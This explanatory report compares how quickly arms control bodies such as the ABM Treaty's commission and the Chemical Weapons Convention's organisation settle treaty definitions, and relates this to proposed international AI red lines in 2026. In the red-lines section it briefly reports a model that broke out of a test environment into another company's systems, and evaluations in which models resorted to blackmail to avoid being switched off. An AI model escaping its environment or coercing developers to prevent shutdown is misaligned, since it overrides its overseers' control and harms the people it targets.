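# How fast arms control bodies settle definitions, compared with the pace of AI progress

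## How treaty definitions are changed after entry into force

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, restricted defences against "strategic ballistic missiles" without defining a strategic missile. By the early 1990s, American engineers were designing interceptors to stop shorter-range missiles. These interceptors might also have been able to stop some strategic missiles, and the treaty did not make clear whether they were legal. The US government proposed a dividing line in November 1993. The parties signed an agreement on one in September 1997, but it never took legal effect.

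Disputes of this kind usually go to an implementation body, which is a commission, council or conference set up by a treaty to run it and settle questions about it. The ABM Treaty had a Standing Consultative Commission, in which delegations from the two governments met in private. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague, with a yearly conference of all parties, an Executive Council of 41 states and a technical staff. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such organisation, only meetings of its parties and a small support office, and its main review conferences take place about every five years. In nearly all these bodies the members are states, and their delegates act on instructions from home, so a body's speed depends largely on how quickly governments can agree.

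### Interpretation, technical change and amendment

States have three ways to change what a treaty term covers without leaving the treaty or writing a new one.

An agreed interpretation records what an existing treaty term means without changing the treaty's words. The parties can record it in a decision, a joint statement or the final document of a conference. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting the treaty must take into account a later agreement between the parties about its meaning. The parties usually act through the treaty's implementation body and decide by consensus, which a single objection can block. The chemical weapons conference may use a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Ratification, the formal consent that in many countries needs a vote in parliament, is normally unnecessary because the states accepted the term when they joined and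 are only clarifying its meaning.

In principle, interpretation is the quickest way to change a definition. But a new interpretation must fit the treaty's existing wording, and legislatures may suspect that it is really an amendment. The 1997 line on missile defences was set out in agreed statements, yet the signatories tied its entry into force to a companion agreement that needed ratification or approval.

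Drafters often put details they expect to become outdated, such as the names of chemicals, in an annex or list that can be changed by a simpler procedure than the main text. Depending on the treaty, the full conference, a smaller council or, more rarely, a body of experts decides on these technical changes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may propose a change to the annex on chemicals. The Executive Council examines the proposal and makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change, it counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the matter goes to the full conference. No state has to ratify the change, because silence counts as consent, which lawyers call tacit acceptance.

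The convention allows this route only for administrative or technical matters, so a party that dislikes a proposal can argue that the proposal is neither. The route is also unavailable when the disputed term is in the body of the treaty, as "strategic" was in the ABM Treaty.

An amendment changes the text of the treaty. Depending on the treaty, the parties adopt it by majority vote or with no state opposed, and states then normally have to ratify it. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise, so two versions of a treaty can be in force at once for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this split but makes amendments harder to bring into force. A majority of all parties must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment before it binds anyone.

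Ratification alone can take longer than the negotiation did. In July 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty on guarding nuclear material against theft, adopted an amendment that extended the treaty to material in use and storage within a country. The amendment took effect in May 2016, almost eleven years later, when enough parties had ratified it.

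### Five stages and two ways of counting

A change to a definition has five stages, whichever route the parties take. First, someone notices that the term no longer fits. This may be an engineer, an intelligence service or a chemist who reads a paper. Second, a state formally proposes a change or complains that another party is using the gap. Third, the parties agree on a text. Fourth, the text takes legal effect. An interpretation can take effect on the day it is adopted, a technical change takes effect after a fixed waiting period, and an amendment must first be ratified unless states agree to apply it provisionally. Fifth, states implement the change at home by rewriting criminal law, export controls or inspectors' instructions. They do this at very different speeds, and a state can be bound by a definition for years before its own manufacturers learn of it.

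Two intervals matter for comparing treaties. Decision time runs from the first formal proposal or complaint about a definition to the adoption of a text. Time to legal effect starts at the same point and ends when the new definition binds states. For the line on missile defences, decision time was three years and ten months. Time to legal effect cannot be measured because the process stopped at the third stage.

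Both intervals leave out the time it takes to notice that a definition needs changing, which can be very long. The nerve agents known as Novichoks are the clearest example. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, publicly disclosed their existence in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 with lists that did not name them. In October 2018, seven months after an attack with one of these agents in the English city of Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of them. The parties agreed in November 2019, and the new entries became binding in June 2020.

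The decision came 13 months after the proposal and took legal effect about 20 months after the proposal. It came 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, though there was no list in operation to change until the convention entered into force, 22 years before the decision.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Counting from the proposal measures how long the procedure takes, which a drafter needs to know when deciding how much power to give a council or how often a conference should meet. This count also starts from a dated document, whereas people notice gaps in many places at once and often in secret. Counting from discovery measures how long the definition had a gap, including the years when no state asked the implementation body to act. A faster procedure would have shortened the 13 months but not the quarter of a century before them, when governments had reasons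 to keep quiet, including a reluctance to publish the structures of unusually dangerous chemicals.

Research on how states first make treaties supports the same conclusion. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and reviewed ten arms control treaties. In most cases, he found, people had worked on technical definitions or verification methods for years, sometimes decades, before official negotiations began. He describes arms control as a continuing conversation in which finished proposals wait for a political opening. If that is right, any starting date is partly a convention, and a quick negotiation may only mean that somebody did the slow work earlier. However, Bennett chose the treaties partly for their record of ratification and compliance, so his sample provides little evidence about preparation that never got a political opening.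 He also studied how treaties are first made rather than how they are later changed, when the parties at least have a body to which they can bring a proposal.

### AI red lines in December 2026

An AI red line is an internationally agreed ban on a specified AI behaviour, capability or use. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the best-known campaign for such bans, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. The signatories urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with the red lines already in operation and strong enforcement in place.

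The organisers' own plan was more modest than that headline. They wanted the year to end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch them. They thought any eventual treaty should contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. That body would sooner or later face the same questions as the ABM commission.

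The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none, and it leaves the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. One example restricts conduct, in that states would not delegate nuclear launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions to AI systems. Another is based on capability and would bar anyone from developing or deploying AI systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

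The wording on self-improvement is likely to age faster than the wording on launch authority. A government knows whether it has given a machine the authority to launch, and a better model does not change the answer, though "critical" leaves room to argue about software that filters warnings or ranks targets. Self-improvement has to be established by testing the system itself, and the result may change with the next release. Suppose a model writes most of the code used to train its successor while an engineer approves the work in batches. Agreed interpretations and technical changes are meant to settle questions such as whether that counts as self-improvement and whether the approval counts as explicit authorisation.

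Political support for red lines grew during 2026. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. On 7 September, in his opening speech to the Human Rights Council, *HRC 63*, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Türk (2026), called on the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to come together around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. He considered AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that several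 laboratories had published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail. Türk's call was directed at a much smaller group than the UN's full membership, which could make agreement easier, but he proposed no text.

Two weeks later, the leaders of several countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, issued a joint appeal, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Meeting when a threshold is crossed, rather than on a fixed schedule, would remove one source of delay. But the appeal asked members only to explore the idea, and neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

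The organisers of the Global Call also scaled down their request. A year earlier, the campaign had asked for a finished agreement by the end of 2026. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the organisers issued with other groups on 24 September, asked governments only to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. The signatories want recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself, limited until it can be done safely. They complained that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits.

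At a summit in Washington in late September, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability, so a treaty that used the word in that sense would cover much less than one about AI.

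After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is effectively a red line on conduct, though not a formal one. Its scope is uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it as covering major military decisions and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. A rule for every military decision that uses AI would cover supply planning and maintenance, while a rule for major strikes could exclude an attack on a single vehicle.

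Governments issued a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris that month, which the Government of the Netherlands classes as a diplomatic statement (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

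No binding international treaty sets red lines of the kind the campaign asked for. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and leaves each party to assess whether certain uses need a ban. The European Union's AI Act does prohibit some practices outright, but only within the Union. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, yet Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging governments on 24 November to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

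The day before, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had asked UN members to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the contents he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He listed no prohibitions, so states that want red lines in the framework will have to propose them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

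## Commissions under the ABM and strategic arms treaties

The American and Soviet governments agreed to the ABM Treaty because both feared that if one country built a defence against missiles, the other would have to build more missiles to get through it. The treaty, which entered into force in October 1972, allowed each country to defend only two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The parties also promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

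Both countries also had radars and missiles for shooting down aircraft, and they wanted to keep them. To prevent either side from turning these into missile defences, the parties agreed in Article VI not to give them the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The negotiators did not define that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, last updated in April 2000.

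The United States had offered its own definition of "tested in an ABM mode" in April 1972. An interceptor would qualify if it flew against a target with the flight path of a strategic missile, flew as part of an ABM test at the same test range, or climbed higher than any aircraft target would require. A radar would qualify if it measured a strategic missile's descent or took part in an ABM test. The definition exempted radars used for range safety or for recording test data. The Soviet Union never adopted it, and over the next 25 years the two governments returned to the phrase three times in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission.

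### How the commission worked

The two governments created the commission in December 1972, and it held its first session in Geneva on 30 May 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission met at least twice a year. Either commissioner could call an extra session, and the two could exchange written messages between sessions. The commission had no inspectors. The commissioners took turns presiding, and a text was adopted only if both accepted it.

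Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Much of what is known about the early years comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing later released by the committee. Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, testified that privacy made the exchanges unusually direct, and that delegates would tolerate the word "cheating" in the room but not in public. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders concluded that the treaty was collapsing. Both men had reason to praise the commission, since they had led the American delegation to it and the Senate was considering a new treaty that relied on it. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that, because of this secrecy, voters who read a specific charge of Soviet cheating in the press got only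 a general assurance in reply.

The commissioners decided little. In Washington, an interagency group studied the intelligence and the president chose which questions to raise. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a Soviet complaint went to the top of the US government by priority cable the same day, and he believed American complaints reached the Soviet leadership about as fast. This short chain of command allowed quick answers when both leaderships wanted them.

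The commission produced its first important text fairly quickly. The treaty and its companion, an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers, required the parties to dismantle or destroy surplus weapons without specifying what that involved. The commissioners settled on a practical test, under which rebuilding a dismantled launcher had to take longer than building a new one. They also gave the parties four months to finish dismantling or destroying the weapons. The foreign ministers signed the procedures in Moscow on 3 July 1974, 13 months after the commission's first session, and the procedures took effect that day.

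### The radar complaint and the 1978 statement

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using a radar from its SA-5 air-defence system to track strategic missiles during flight tests. The radar might have been recording data for those tests, and it might also have been part of an attempt to give the SA-5 some ability to stop missiles. For that, the system would have needed many more tests and visible changes to its other parts.

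The United States raised the matter in early 1975, at a special session it had requested. Graybeal defended the wait, saying Washington needed to be sure of its facts, and he considered protecting intelligence sources critical in deciding how to raise any issue. The Soviet delegation answered that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The Americans had written that exemption into their own statement, and Graybeal conceded that it might have hurt them. Even so, the suspicious radar activity stopped soon afterwards.

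The complaint changed Soviet behaviour within months, but agreeing on a definition took almost four years. The commissioners discussed the treaty's unclear provisions during 1977 and 1978 and initialled an Agreed Statement on 1 November 1978. In 2000, the Congressional Research Service described the statement's specific provisions as still classified. Each side used the statement's criteria to judge its own tests.

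The rules for radars are clearest from a declaration that Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, read out on the day of the initialling. His Soviet counterpart, Ustinov (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, used the same words. The parties kept the exemption for radars built and used only as test instruments, but they limited where the most capable ones could stand. They measured capability by a radar's "potential", which is its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. The strictest rules applied to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once:

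| Radar used only as a test instrument | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, measuring strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places at which strategic missiles are aimed in tests |
| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, not measuring strategic missiles | Anywhere, for purposes consistent with the treaty |
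| Not phased-array | Anywhere, for purposes consistent with the treaty |

The commissioners also agreed that a radar used for another purpose would not count as tracking a strategic missile that happened to cross its field of view. Early-warning radars and radars that follow objects in space were allowed to track missiles as part of their normal work. Any remaining doubts about a particular radar would go back to the commission.

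The Soviet delegation had defended the SA-5 radar by describing its purpose, which an outsider can rarely prove or disprove. The 1978 statement still relied partly on purpose, but it added a radar's type, power and location, which the other side might be able to check from a distance. The parties began applying the statement on the day they initialled it, without ratification.

Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that clear definitions prevent misunderstandings, but that an exact numerical limit on testing in an ABM mode could have encouraged the other side to design around it. A looser phrase gave each government more room to challenge conduct it disliked. The SA-5 case partly supports him, since a vague term was enough to get the activity stopped. But the vagueness also gave the Soviet Union a plausible defence, and another government in its position might have kept the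 radar running.

### The 1985 understanding on air-defence equipment

Air-defence equipment at ABM test ranges remained a source of suspicion because, if an air-defence radar was on during a nearby ABM interceptor test, the other side could not easily tell whether the two were working together. The Standing Consultative Commission addressed this in its *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III*, signed on 6 June 1985. Each party promised not to launch strategic missiles towards an ABM test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating.

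The parties allowed one exception, for the sudden appearance of a hostile or unidentified aircraft. A government that used it had to explain the circumstances to the other within 30 days. The ban on running the two kinds of equipment at the same time was simpler to apply than the 1978 rule, because nobody had to establish what a radar was for.

The understanding took effect on signature, six years and seven months after the statement it supplemented. The text does not record when either side first complained, so how long the decision took is unknown. The understanding does show that the commission could still finish a narrow technical job when relations were poor. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes the commission as particularly active under President Carter. It says the Reagan administration played the commission down between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of cheating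 made useful dialogue harder.

Larger disputes remained unresolved in those years. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the treaty, and the two sides were still arguing about it at the treaty's 1988 review. The American delegation's instructions for that review, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, were to keep the conference to a week at most and to avoid accepting any new constraints. In a two-party commission, one government that wants no new constraints can delay decisions by itself.

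### Agreed Statement D and the broad interpretation

The negotiators of 1972 knew that lasers or particle beams might one day be used instead of rockets to stop missiles, so they provided for a definition to be updated later. NTI's *ABM Treaty* summarises Agreed Statement D, one of several texts attached to the treaty, as saying that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created, the parties would discuss specific limits on them in the commission.

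In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a nationwide missile defence. Many of its ideas involved weapons in space. For years, the US government had understood the ABM Treaty's ban on developing, testing or deploying space-based defences as absolute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. In late 1985, the administration announced a different reading, which became known as the broad interpretation.

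Supporters of the broad reading argued that the ban covered only the kinds of system that existed in 1972, which were interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. In their view, Agreed Statement D put newer technologies in a separate category that the parties had promised only to discuss, so either country could develop and test such systems until the two agreed on limits. Defenders of the older, narrow reading held that the ban on space-based systems applied to every technology, so development and testing would be lawful only if the parties first agreed to allow them. If the commission failed to agree, the United States would be free to test under the broad reading, while the ban would stay in place under the narrow one.

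The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued for the broad reading on practical grounds, saying that American scientists had progressed faster than expected and that the narrow reading was keeping them from realistic tests. This explains why the administration wanted a looser treaty, but it is weak evidence of what the two governments agreed to in 1972.

The Soviet Union rejected the new reading and insisted on the treaty "as signed in 1972". At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 it asked for tighter restrictions, which the Los Angeles Times took as an implicit admission that the existing text would not stop the American programme. That inference is not very strong, because a government may also ask for clearer wording when the other party disputes the old wording.

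Opposition from the US Senate mattered more. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000), senators thought a president would set a dangerous precedent by reinterpreting a treaty without the consent of the Senate, which had approved it. Congress restricted funding for tests that would have relied on the broad reading. In 1988, the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that the United States would interpret it as the president and the Senate had jointly understood it at the time. Podvig doubts that the Soviet Union could have held the United States to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty without the Senate's help.

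The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in July 1993, nearly eight years after the dispute began. An election settled the matter, not the commission to which Agreed Statement D had assigned questions about new technologies.

### The line between strategic and theatre defences

Later in 1993 the two governments returned to Article VI to define the difference between strategic and shorter-range missiles. Iraq had fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, and American forces wanted better protection against such theatre missiles, which are built for use within a region. A Pentagon review found that tests of the army's planned interceptor, THAAD, would break the treaty as the US government then understood it.

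The difficulty arose because the two governments had listed a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic in 1972. If that range was the lower limit for strategic missiles, any defence tested against a longer-range missile could fall under the treaty. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, and the short-range submarine missiles had gone out of service.

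In November 1993 the US proposed that a defence should fall under the treaty only if it had shown that it could destroy a missile travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia was worried less about tests than about what a fast interceptor might do in a war, even if it had never been tested against a strategic missile. In early 1994 it proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second. It also wanted limits on the number and location of theatre defences. THAAD would have met the speed limit, but two interceptor options for the US Navy would have exceeded it.

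In 1994 the United States said it would accept the 3-kilometre limit for land-based interceptors and some naval ones. Republicans won control of Congress that November and urged the president to suspend the talks, and the commission postponed its discussions for the first half of 1995. The administration then withdrew its offer to limit interceptor speed. It had already declared in January 1995, on its own authority, that THAAD complied with the treaty, and it carried out the first test in April. Podvig argues that without the talks Russia could have filed a formal complaint about the test, but while the question was under negotiation it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

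In November 1995 the negotiators decided to handle slower and faster interceptors separately. They agreed on the slower ones during 1996 and put off the faster ones. A signing ceremony was set for 31 October 1996, but Russia refused at the last minute to sign an agreement that covered only slower interceptors. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock in Helsinki in March 1997. The commission finished the remaining text on 21 August (Cerniello, *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*), and the parties signed on 26 September.

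The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) automatically exempts interceptors that fly no faster than 3 kilometres per second from the ABM Treaty's limits, provided their test targets fly no faster than 5 kilometres per second and have a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. Two rules were meant to close obvious loopholes. Speed is measured relative to the Earth, and a missile tested even once against a ballistic target counts as an interceptor in all its launches. The statement left the 1978 definition of "tested in an ABM mode" unchanged.

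For faster interceptors, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) sets the same limits on targets and bans space-based interceptors, including substitutes based on other physical principles. Meeting these limits did not automatically put a faster system outside the treaty, and each country would still judge for itself whether its system complied. After almost four years, the parties had agreed on a firm rule for the slower systems, which worried Russia least, but had largely left decisions about the faster ones to national governments.

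Neither statement took effect, because both depended on a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The memorandum, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, could enter into force only after all five signatories had ratified or approved it. The Clinton administration had wanted to approve it without a Senate vote, but the Senate made the administration promise one as a condition of approving an unrelated treaty change. Many senators thought the ABM Treaty was out of date and wanted a chance to debate it.

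The administration then decided to wait until the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty on reducing nuclear warheads. Russian legislators, in turn, planned to block START II from entering into force until the 1997 agreements were ratified. They approved START II in April 2000, but by then Washington was seeking permission for a limited defence of the whole United States, which the 1997 agreements would not have allowed. Clinton left office without sending the agreements to the Senate. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the ABM Treaty ended six months later.

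### Why two-party bodies are sometimes fast

| Question | Raised | Text agreed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as dismantling a launcher | May 1973 (first session) | June 1974 | 3 July 1974 |
| When a radar is "tested in an ABM mode" | Early 1975 | 1 November 1978 | Same day |
| What counts as a "heavy" missile | Early 1975 | June 1979 | Never |
| Air-defence equipment at ABM test ranges | Not recorded in the text | 6 June 1985 | Same day |
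| Strategic and theatre defences | November 1993 | August 1997 | Never |

Even with only two parties, the commission did not always settle questions quickly. In early 1975 the same people took up several questions at about the same time. One was a Soviet query about 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had retired by the end of 1966 without destroying them to the standard that the commission later set. The Americans replied that the launchers were obsolete and outside the agreement, but they supplied information on their condition, and discussion ceased in mid-1975. That was quick, but Graybeal recalled that the Soviet side kept the issue alive as a bargaining chip until negotiators excluded the launchers by name in SALT II, the offensive arms treaty of 1979.

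The dispute over heavy missiles lasted more than four years. The 1972 interim agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy", and the United States had announced its own definition unilaterally. The Soviet Union then tested the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. American analysts needed time to measure it, and officials argued about how to respond. After the United States complained, the two governments moved the question from the commission to the SALT II talks. Graybeal thought this sensible, because a country that negotiates the same point in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice". SALT II defined heavy missiles by launch weight and payload, but the treaty never entered into force.

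The United States could answer the question about Atlas and Titan launchers by providing information, and the Soviet Union could end the worry about the SA-5 by switching off a radar. Neither had to give up a weapon it wanted, and because the commission worked in private, neither had to admit a fault in public. By contrast, a definition of "heavy" would have decided whether the Soviet Union could deploy its new missile, and the line on theatre defences would have decided which interceptors the United States could build. Two governments can take as long as a large conference to agree on a definition when a major programme depends on it.

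The number of parties also explains less of the delay than it seems to. Five states negotiated the 1997 agreements, but the head of the US arms control agency testified that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had not complicated the talks on theatre defences. Most of the delay came from the United States and Russia. A wider group of states settled another definitional dispute in about seven months. In November 1990, Western governments objected that the Soviet Union was transferring equipment to naval units to keep it outside the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union made a binding pledge to count that equipment.

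Domestic approval made more difference to legal effect than negotiating time did. The 1978 statement and the 1997 agreements both took almost four years to negotiate, long enough for several generations of AI models. The 1978 text applied at once because both governments treated it as part of running the treaty. In 1997 the parties chose a form that needed approval in five countries. The Soviet Union's collapse had raised a similar question of succession under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The parties to that treaty brought in Ukraine and Belarus through agreements reached in its Special Verification Commission, and the Senate did not ask to review them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

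Later negotiators tried to preserve this quicker route. START, signed in 1991, had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both commissions could change technical provisions in the treaties' protocols without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Both governments still had to attend and agree. New START's commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off the session planned for Cairo in November 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

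## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changing a list and agreeing a meaning

In 2018 and 2019, the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to change one of its lists in less than a third of the time the United States and the Soviet Union had needed to define a radar test. A timetable written into the treaty helped. It also helped that the drafters had kept the ban separate from the lists, so the parties were arguing about inspections rather than whether a poison was legal.

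### A general ban and three lists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, runs the convention. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The type and amount of the chemical must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

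Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that it applies whether or not a chemical appears on a list. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists and industry uses it in huge quantities, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. An OPCW mission reported its use as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), CBW Events' series of daily reports from the meeting, records that Russia called the mission's report "a distorted image of reality". That dispute was about what had happened in Douma, so a longer list of chemicals would not have settled it.

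The lists, called Schedules, decide which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as a list of chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, with Schedule 3 for those that industry uses widely. The Schedules open with a statement, reproduced in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

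The convention therefore banned novichoks as weapons from the day it entered into force in 1997, although Schedule 1 did not mention them. A government that made one to poison somebody was breaking the treaty, but a government that studied them in a defence laboratory generally did not have to tell anyone. Kelle points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that some novichoks already fell under a Schedule 2 entry, but the rules for Schedule 2 are lighter.

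Listing a chemical on Schedule 1 changes what governments must report. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state must declare where it works with the chemical, describe the facility, and report every year on past and planned activities. Inspectors visit the site, and the state must give notice before sending the chemical to another country. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

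### The timetable in Article XV

Only a state party to the convention can propose a change to the Schedules. It sends the text to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and has 60 days to work out what the change would mean for the convention. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it, so the two periods overlap.

The parties then have 90 days to object to the Council's recommendation, whether it is for approval or rejection. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the conference of all parties. There, under the convention's *Article VIII*, the chair must first seek consensus and put off any vote for 24 hours, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. One state can therefore delay a change until the next conference but cannot veto it.

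After the parties approve a change, the Director-General notifies them, and the change binds all of them 180 days later, including any that voted against it. The Council or the conference can choose a different waiting period.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* also requires all changes to the chemicals annex to follow this route. Otherwise, an opponent could move a proposal into the amendment procedure and defeat it with a single negative vote. The table compares the treaty's deadlines with the dates of the joint proposal on novichoks. Most of the proposal's dates appear in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

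| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal on novichoks | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None set | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
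| Notification | None set | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The proposal took 407 days to reach a decision and 600 days to take legal effect. The Director-General and the Council used almost all the time they had, and Russia objected five days before its deadline. The proposal then waited 232 days, more than half of the 407, for the annual conference.

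If no party had objected, the parties would have approved the joint proposal in mid-April 2019, and it could have taken effect that October, about a year after its submission. Even an unopposed change can therefore take a year, half of it the waiting period after approval. Governments need some of this time to review their national laws, which the OPCW told them to do before the new entries took effect. The OPCW also gave existing laboratories until 2 October 2020 to submit their first declarations.

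### Two rival proposals

States were discussing a change to the list six months before anyone formally proposed one. On 4 April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Guatemala asked the OPCW's staff whether the incident might require using Article XV. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the Schedules. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the countries calling for changes did not fully appreciate that a member state had to submit the request. The convention's Scientific Advisory Board also recommended considering new entries, but like the Director-General, it could not propose them.

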